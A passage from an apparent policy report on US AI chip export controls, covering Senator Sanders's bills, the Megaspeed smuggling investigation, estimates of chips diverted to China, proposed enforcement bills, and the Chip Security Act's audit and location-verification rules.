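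The aims conflict more directly in negotiations with Beijing. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits to AI during Xi's state visit in September, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards." A fixed ban on Blackwells would keep Trump from offering those chips in exchange for such an agreement, while S. 4214 would allow their sale to every country, but on terms few would accept.

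### Support in Congress

Sanders introduced S. 4214 without cosponsors. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, although Banking normally handles export controls. The tracker congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists no progress after the day the bill was introduced. Opposition to data centers is much broader than support for the export ban. By March, more than 100 local communities had adopted their own moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders has found common cause on the issue with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

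Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the superintelligence bill. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach." The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

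Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar said in September that the superintelligence ban should be a top priority for Democrats if they won the House and Senate, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have since won both chambers, but without enough seats to override a veto on their own. Trump told the United Nations that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence."

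## Megaspeed and chip smuggling: the evidence of diversion and how it is policed

Limits on licensed sales don't stop chips from reaching China without a license. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were getting there this way. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. The scale of the smuggling is much less certain. One guilty plea covers 1,776 chips, prosecutors allege that smugglers moved tens of thousands more, and the most detailed public estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Much of the argument in Congress is about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that has not been charged with a crime.

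### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. It sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to rent their computing power to customers in China. Such rentals were generally legal until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in November 2026.

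Megaspeed got most of its chips through the American arm of a Chinese company that the US government had penalized for supplying the military, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which summarizes a 2025 New York Times investigation. Nvidia said at the time that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed would have needed a US license for the chips if its ultimate parent were Chinese.

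Reuters later obtained records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The total includes loans and customer deposits as well as equipment, so it is not what Megaspeed spent on chips. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which carries the Reuters findings. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

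The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on a gap between two counts. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage or in transit, and the two counts may not cover the same dates. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

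According to DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*, the technology news site The Information alleged that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief, helped move about 240,000 GPUs worth $7.5 billion to China. That is far more than Megaspeed's known imports, so if the figure is right, other companies must have bought many of the chips. The chip models also differ. The Information described mostly H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI thinks most of the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites were Blackwells.

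### From Commerce to the Justice Department

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. That September, an official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the New York Times investigation. A company could easily ship boxed equipment elsewhere after an inspection. American officials suspected some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

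In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this timeline from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 16, 2026. The statement gives no reason for Nvidia's decision. Chris McGuire, the former official who opposes all AI chip exports to China, says the company kept buying chips anyway, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

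In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the Commerce investigators, who had declined to meet the company. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work, and it took over the case late that year. This sequence does not show that Nvidia caused the transfer. BIS can impose civil penalties, but the Justice Department prosecutes crimes and often takes the lead when an investigation finds possible criminal violations. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce says its staff followed procedure. Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while asking Washington for help in tracing servers, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that Singapore received little help.

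US intelligence officials concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, The New York Times reported in October 2026. Their conclusion, even if correct, would not show where the chips went. Other officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and Jensen Huang, who had an affair with her, says he never believed it.

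### The Entity List decision

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with its parent company, four subsidiaries and Alibaba's Apex. BIS reviews license applications for sales to them under a presumption of denial. Shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

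BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, a judgment it can make without proving that they have smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Beijing called Washington's treatment of the company an abuse of export controls and promised to protect its interests, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*.

The listing came about two years after BIS first inspected Megaspeed and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. According to a 2025 Federal Register notice, Commerce chairs the interagency committee that controls the list, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury are also members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that Commerce "has the pen".

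The risk of alerting Megaspeed to the criminal investigation is a weak reason for the delay in listing it, because the company had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief. The delay may have had more to do with policy toward China. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had also held off on listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). But that pause does not explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the list between June and October 2025.

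McGuire also noticed that the rule omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the omission could have left a large gap. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that other rules already cover the chips and that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. Either way, the listing does not recover chips Megaspeed already has.

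### What Huang conceded

Huang first conceded on December 1, in closed-door questioning under oath, that some chips had been diverted to China. Two days later he said so publicly, but he still maintained that Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed. He blamed a long supply chain in which Nvidia's chips go into other companies' servers and pass through several owners. AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* quotes him as saying the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

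He also gave a reason to doubt Nvidia's earlier assurances. Equipment often sits in boxes for weeks or months before a data center installs it, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Teter then put the company on the no-sell list in June 2025. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, a remark that senators read back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia had not been able to look everywhere, so its finding does not rule out diversion. Huang testified that he learned about the no-sell decision only "sometime later" and could not recall when.

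Huang's ignorance could become a legal question. Nvidia says it never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. The Business Times notes that export law treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. What Nvidia's staff did about the unopened boxes may therefore matter more than what Huang believed.

### What prosecutors have charged and proved

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to send servers to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to order $2.5 billion of servers, used forged documents and set out fake equipment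 for auditors to count. Prosecutors say the men also moved identification labels from the real servers to substitutes. Super Micro was not charged and says the men broke its rules.

Greg Lui, who owns the California company Earthmade Computer, faces charges over a simpler scheme. In January 2024 he ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed they went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the order would have included 216 H100s at about $35,000 each. Authorities arrested him in October 2026, nearly three years after the order.

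Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of exporting servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, using paperwork that listed Japan as the destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

| Case | Amount said to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Guilty plea |
| Super Micro employees | At least $510 million of servers | Charged, March 2026 |
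| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | Charged, September 2026 |
| Taiwan group | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Charged in Taiwan |
| Megaspeed | Unknown; about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | Under investigation |

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a Blackwell B200 counts as more than two H100s. An H200 counts as one because it has the same processor, so Epoch's median estimate is about 1.7 times the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected China's own factories to make in 2026.

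Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. To estimate how many left legitimate channels, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), reduced the total for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. To estimate how many were for sale inside China, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold per year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added some for buyers who do not use dealers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and Epoch AI blended the two.

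The share of smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to justify. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. The count of allegedly smuggled chips is also uncertain, because two unproved cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000.

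CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. The two estimates give only limited support to each other because Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS.

SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China, but doesn't give a chip count or explain how it converted chips to gigawatts. If the figure covers only the chips' rated power, it would mean about 2.1 million H200s, above Epoch AI's range. If it covers whole servers, at about 10 kilowatts for eight H200s, it would mean 1.2 million, within the range. SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026.

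Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order. However, countries often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

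Even with these doubts, Nvidia's old position that there was no evidence of diversion is hard to defend. The low end of Epoch AI's range would still be a large addition to China's computing power. The high end would mean that most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 had been smuggled, and that the fight over licensed H200s was about a smaller source of chips than smuggling.

### How BIS looks for diverted chips

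BIS checks on exported chips mainly through paperwork and occasional visits. In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Agents can also fly in, as they did for Megaspeed, but they need the host government's cooperation. An inspector who counts boxes or reads labels can miss fake servers like those in the Super Micro case.

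Investigators can sometimes stop chips before they arrive. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the alleged front company well before the indictment, and authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the Hao Global investigation. More often, investigators find a smuggler and then trace past shipments. In the cases that *5G CATS* (2026) reviews, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

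The penalties for chip smuggling are heavy but hard to enforce against brokers in China. Lui could get up to 20 years in prison on the export conspiracy count alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. BIS can also fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. One Chinese broker in Epoch AI's table bought chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a gain of $50 million before costs. The maximum fine would be $360 million, so even a one-in-four chance of paying it should make the trade unattractive. But selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and BIS has little means of collecting from a broker there. The penalties best deter people like Lui, who live or own property within reach of American courts.

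The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that export penalties have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. They gave no dollar figures for the increase, and it covers every kind of export case, so it is poor evidence of how well BIS polices AI chips.

### Rewards, longer deadlines and specialists

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects and protect them from retaliation. If BIS collected the maximum fine on a $7.6 million order like Earthmade's, an informant could receive $1.5 million to $4.6 million. That could be many years' pay for a warehouse worker in Kuala Lumpur, who may know which servers are fakes when an auditor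 does not. But because the reward comes out of the fine, neither BIS nor the informant would receive anything if the violator were a front company with no money.

Warner has also introduced four bills with Republican Jon Husted, according to The Siasat Daily. One would extend the deadline for bringing civil or criminal cases under ECRA from five years to ten. No AI chip case so far would have benefited, because the chip controls date from October 2022 and the deadline for the earliest violations does not pass until October 2027. The extension would help with schemes that investigators discover later, and would cover more of them if Congress passed it before October 2027, since a new deadline generally cannot revive an expired criminal case.

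The BIS STRENGTH Act would let the bureau hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for terms of up to five years. They could compare customs records with company ownership to identify suspicious buyers. Twenty-five would be few for monitoring worldwide trade, but many compared with the staff BIS has had abroad.

The ADVERSARIES Act would make BIS review whether American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can buy goods that their parents cannot. The review might examine businesses such as Megaspeed's main supplier, the American arm of a penalized Chinese company. The fourth bill, the China AI Power Report Act, would require a yearly assessment of China's AI capabilities that also tracks export evasion. It could give Congress an official estimate to compare with Epoch AI's.

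None of these bills would have forced a decision on Megaspeed. BIS had suspected the company since 2024, so better tips and more analysts might have strengthened the evidence without getting the company blacklisted any sooner. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a separate bill that would require Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to blacklist Megaspeed.

### Could more enforcement replace tracking?

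Relying on enforcement makes the most sense if a few large buyers account for most smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. Companies that buy chips by the tens of thousands need warehouses, power and financing, all of which investigators can check. A few dozen inspectors might find many of the missing chips by making surprise visits to the biggest buyers in Southeast Asia and switching on a sample of servers instead of counting boxes.

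But large schemes are also the easiest to notice, so a list of known cases will make smuggling look more concentrated than it is. In 2024, reporters found dozens of Chinese dealers, many selling only a few dozen chips a month. Inspecting every company that might supply them would take far more people than any of these bills provides.

The other limit is that enforcement takes time. By the time authorities arrested Lui, any H100s that reached China in early 2024 could have been training models for more than two years. A requirement to verify chips' location, as in the Chip Security Act, could reveal a missing chip within days or weeks if the checks worked. It would be less useful for chips still in their boxes, because an unpowered chip cannot respond to a signal. BIS would then have to send someone to inspect them, and Commerce would have to be willing to act on the findings.

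## The Chip Security Act: a duty to verify where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require checks on whether AI chips shipped abroad have gone on to China. The first version, from May 2025, called for location verification on every exported chip. Under the latest public version, from June 2026, Commerce could instead accept an auditor's visits, or an American company's statement that it still has all its chips. This looser version addresses many of the chip industry's objections to the first, but it lets Commerce decide how strict the checks will be.

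### How the duty changed

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and keep them from starting up without a proper license. The *Chip Security Act*, which he and seven other House members later introduced on May 15, 2025, was milder than that plan. Its lead sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and the group has four members from each party. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the companion bill.

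Huizenga's original text gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before their export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. License holders would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. Commerce would also spend a year studying further measures, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing or disabling them. If it found suitable measures, it would have to require them within another two years.

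By July the drafters had removed both studies. Their marked-up version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the 180 days to a year and added audits and company certifications as acceptable checks. It also specified that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside a permitted area. Foster still wants such controls and plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

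The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged the Super Micro employees. The vote was 42–0 according to the Office of Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The substitute no longer specifically required location verification. It required "reliable verification" of whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern," as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

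In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the U.S. House's defense bill. Two changes of wording made it weaker than the committee's March text, under which Commerce would have to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable." Under the amendment, Commerce would have to do so only to the extent consistent with recommendations that it would itself send to Congress. The amendment also changed "includes" to "may include" in the provision for Commerce's final rule to contain a duty to report failed checks, which made that duty optional.

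| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Can audits be enough? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to BIS | Required on credible information of diversion or tampering | Required when a check fails | Commerce may require them |
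| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |
| Latest date for stronger mechanisms | About three years after enactment | About four years | About four years |

Eastland reports that the final defense package, still unreleased on December 4, will include this bill too, with "minimal changes." The June version is therefore the best available guide to the final text. Even a minimal change could matter, since replacing "may" with "shall" would restore the duty to report.

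### What would count as a check

The June text accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks in which the chip exchanges messages with a trusted server at a known place, often called pings
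- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept yearly statements from Microsoft about a data center in Japan but require pings and inspections for a little-known company in Malaysia.

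News reports often make the bill sound stricter than its June text. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. This description is close to the May 2025 bill. The June text allows Commerce to impose both duties but does not require it to impose either.

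The kill-switch clause specifies that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it does not forbid Commerce to require them. A separate clause preserves all the department's other export-control powers, so an administration that wanted kill switches would have to argue that ECRA already allowed it to require them.

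The wording on hardware is also slightly looser. The July 2025 draft explicitly did not mandate "hardware-based" location verification, while the June text rules out only a mandate for physical changes. Commerce could therefore require software that uses security features already in the chip.

The checks apply only to data-center chips outside the United States. They exempt companies that manufacture chips without designing them, such as TSMC. The duty begins when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would cover the large stock of Nvidia chips already in Southeast Asia only if they changed hands or crossed another border.

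### One order for a Malaysian data center

Suppose the president signs the June text in December 2026. Commerce must start assessing possible mechanisms that day and report to Congress within 210 days, in July 2027. A proposed rule is due in September and the final rule in December. Soon afterward, a Malaysian cloud company orders 27 servers containing 216 AI chips, as many as in the Earthmade case.

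Under the bill, an exporter would need a mechanism for checking on the chips, in addition to any license that BIS's other rules require. The bill does not specify whether Nvidia, the server manufacturer or the data center must provide the mechanism. Commerce would have to ask for public comment on who is responsible and then decide in its rule.

When the servers ship, Commerce can enter them in a record of exported chips, with the address in Malaysia and the name of the user. It can demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips. The May 2025 version let it demand information only from companies with an export license or other authorization. The wider power matters because chips often pass through several companies, and the license holder may know less than the warehouse operator. Refusing to answer would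 violate ECRA, which carries heavy penalties.

Suppose a smuggler sends all 27 servers to Shenzhen a week after they arrive. If Commerce requires regular pings, the servers either stop responding or send responses that do not fit a location in Malaysia. The company responsible then has a "reasonable time" to check whether the equipment is merely faulty. If the final rule includes the optional reporting duty, the company must then tell BIS. If Commerce accepts a yearly audit instead of pings, it might be 2029 before anyone looks for the servers.

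Sending the servers to Indonesia would be harder to catch. Indonesia is not under an arms embargo, so the mechanism would not have to detect the move unless Commerce adds the country to the list. This is a weakness because smugglers often send goods through several countries. Commerce could still check the servers' location under a separate power in the bill, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

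If the Malaysian company kept the servers and rented them to a Chinese AI developer over the internet, the servers would pass every location check. If BIS discovered that the servers were in Shenzhen, it would have a lead to investigate and a reason to stop further sales to the company, but nothing in the bill would turn the servers off.

### A record of exported chips

The record could be one of the bill's more useful parts. With a current record, BIS could have seen how many chips Megaspeed was supposed to have at each site and sent inspectors to look for the roughly 50,000 that are unaccounted for.

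The drafters had trouble defining the record. An August 2025 discussion draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), contains a bracketed question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June text would require the record to include the location and current user of each exported product, but it does not specify how often Commerce must update the record or whether it must contain serial numbers. Without serial numbers, an inspector could count the chips at a site but could not tell whether they were the right ones.

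The bill also doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of exported chips. Rehman, a blogger who has no legal training and opposes the race to build more powerful AI, thinks it should require one, partly because a future treaty on AI might need to verify where chips are. The enforcement case for a mandatory record is strong, since Commerce can't easily find missing chips without knowing where they should be. The treaty case is weaker, at least for this bill, because a treaty that limited AI development in several countries would probably have to count chips in the United States, which the bill excludes.

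### What the budget estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten extra employees and $12 million through 2031 to write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress.

That list does not include visits to data centers. Ten people could not do all this and also inspect sites across Asia often enough to deter smuggling. If Commerce relies on audits, it will need private auditors, help from other governments or a larger budget. The bill does not say who should carry out or pay for the audits. An auditor chosen and paid by the data center would have a conflict of interest.

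The estimate also covers little of the cost to companies. It does not include what Nvidia would spend on a location check, or what a Malaysian data center would spend on audits. Under the law on federal mandates, the budget office does not count a new condition on an export license as a mandate, because nobody has a right to the license. It counted only what companies without licenses would spend to give Commerce information, and expected this to stay below the legal threshold of $214 million in 2026.

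Nvidia could probably afford the location check. A cost of $500 million a year, for example, would be about 0.1% of its revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that pings would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The cost is a bigger concern for small data centers, especially if the Commerce Department makes them host auditors several times a year.

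### Would trusted countries get more chips?

Supporters say verification would allow more exports. In his original text, Huizenga argued that if officials could detect smuggling, they could loosen controls and allow larger, faster shipments to partner countries. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, supporters expect that companies could sell sensitive chips to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips will end up in China.

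The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An official who cannot tell whether a buyer will keep its chips has to treat honest and dishonest buyers much alike. Reliable checks would let the official approve an honest buyer's next order with more confidence.

But the bill does not require Commerce to approve anything faster. The July 2025 draft suggested expedited licensing for chips with stronger security. The June text instead calls only for Commerce to develop incentives and recommend any changes that would make the controls more flexible. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more licenses under the bill. Total exports could still rise if BIS refused risky buyers and approved larger orders from the rest, but Congress would be relying on Commerce to approve those larger orders.

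On November 17, however, Commerce announced restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries in the region, where Chinese companies have rented computing power to train AI models, according to The Standard. Location checks would not address concerns about remote access, so Malaysia would probably need controls on remote users as well as location checks before Washington allowed it many more chips.

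### Cost, trust and an unproven technique

Before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." This objection applies to the bill as Huizenga introduced it, but much less to the June text, which requires no on-chip mechanism if Commerce decides that audits are reliable enough.

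A coalition of technology trade associations, including the CCIA and the semiconductor association, asked Congress to evaluate the options with NIST, the federal standards agency, before prescribing any requirement. The June text partly meets this request by requiring Commerce to consult industry and security experts, analyze costs and recommend feasible mechanisms before it writes the rule, though the bill does not name NIST. The groups would prefer to finish the evaluation before Congress decides whether to impose a mandate, but under the bill Commerce would conduct it with a deadline already running.

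The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the industry's position a "Catch-22." The trade associations want proof that location checks work at global scale, but oppose the requirement that would lead companies to use them at that scale. The group cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia's own statement that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop."

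Foster also says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, though never in writing, that they could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Foster's account is accurate, an engineer's belief that something can be built is weaker evidence than a test against smugglers trying to defeat it. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

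Commerce may at first require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, which is a sensible protection against impossible demands. But this wording could exclude a better technique that engineers perfect in 2027, and Commerce would then have to wait for a second assessment, due two years after enactment, before requiring it. That assessment must estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. This is the right measure, since smugglers will continue as long as defeating a check costs them less than they earn from the chips.

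The concern about customers' trust applies even if the technique works. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but argues that a government mandate would suggest that Washington was extending its control over American AI products. Foreign governments already had reason to wonder about such control in August 2025. While Nvidia was denying that its chips had backdoors, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that the administration was discussing changes to chips for better location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

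Some buyers would dislike having their names and addresses in a US government record. The June text extends ECRA's confidentiality rules to this information, but those rules also let Congress obtain licensing records, and Brian Mast published the names of Chinese buyers in November 2026. Audits could offend customers as much as pings do, because a government that objects to a short message from a server may object more strongly to American-approved inspectors walking through its data center.

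For now, though, disappointed buyers have few alternatives. Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, let alone supply Southeast Asia and the Gulf at scale. If that changes, the risk to American sales will grow, and the bill includes a waiver for that case. Commerce could suspend any requirement if it found that the checks placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

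These conditions would be hard to meet honestly while foreign competitors sell so few advanced chips. The drafters have tightened this part of the bill, since the July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice. But neither version gives Congress a special way to block a waiver, and the June text also extends ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review. A determined administration could probably grant a weakly justified waiver without losing in court.

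### Would an audit catch missing servers?

An audit works if the auditor arrives unexpectedly and tests the equipment. Suppose that smugglers have replaced 100 of a data center's 1,000 servers with empty cases. If an auditor picks 30 servers at random and runs a program on each, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

An auditor who reads all 1,000 labels could find no fakes if the smugglers had relabeled them, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. That check would still count as one of the bill's "inventories" but would miss the smuggling.

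With two weeks' notice of an audit, a company could also borrow working servers from another site. Rehman criticizes the bill for requiring "periodic" audits instead of random ones, and compares them unfavorably with nuclear inspections. The criticism is fair, but the bill requires the mechanism to enable "reliable verification," which gives Commerce a basis for insisting on surprise visits. An auditor with a detailed record could also confirm that the servers in the room were the ones the company had bought.

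Statements by American companies would work best for a company like Microsoft that runs its own data center. Under the June text, such a statement counts only if the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including repairs and disposal. Earthmade, an American company, could not have met that condition after selling its servers to a buyer in Malaysia. But the text has no limit on foreign ownership like the 10% limit in the GAIN AI Act, so an American company with a Chinese parent might qualify unless Commerce refused to trust it.

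Congress has a reasonable case for allowing audits. Some customers keep sensitive computers off outside networks, so those computers cannot exchange pings with a distant server. The CAIS Action Fund defends the flexible options partly because of these customers. Audits would also cover servers still in their boxes.

For most large data centers, audits would be better as a backup to pings. Pings can run every day, and Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest option to evade. If a group of servers stopped replying, BIS could send an inspector to that site instead of choosing one from a long list. The June text allows Commerce to require this combination, but it also allows yearly visits by appointment, with no duty to report what the auditor finds. If the bill passes unchanged, Commerce will have to name its preferred mechanisms in the report due in July 2027, about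 two months before it must propose the rule. That would give Congress some time to object to a weak plan.

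## How a chip's location can be verified, and whether it could be disabled remotely

The Chip Security Act would accept pings as a way to check an AI chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. This can show that a chip is not in China, but it can't disable one that is. To stop a smuggled chip from working, the manufacturer would have to build in a separate mechanism, such as a license that the chip must keep renewing. The debate over the bill often confuses tracking chips with disabling them, and several common objections to tracking are actually objections to disabling.

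### From a reply time to a distance

Network researchers have known since at least 2004 that they can locate a computer by timing its replies. Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS analysis that later proposals build on.

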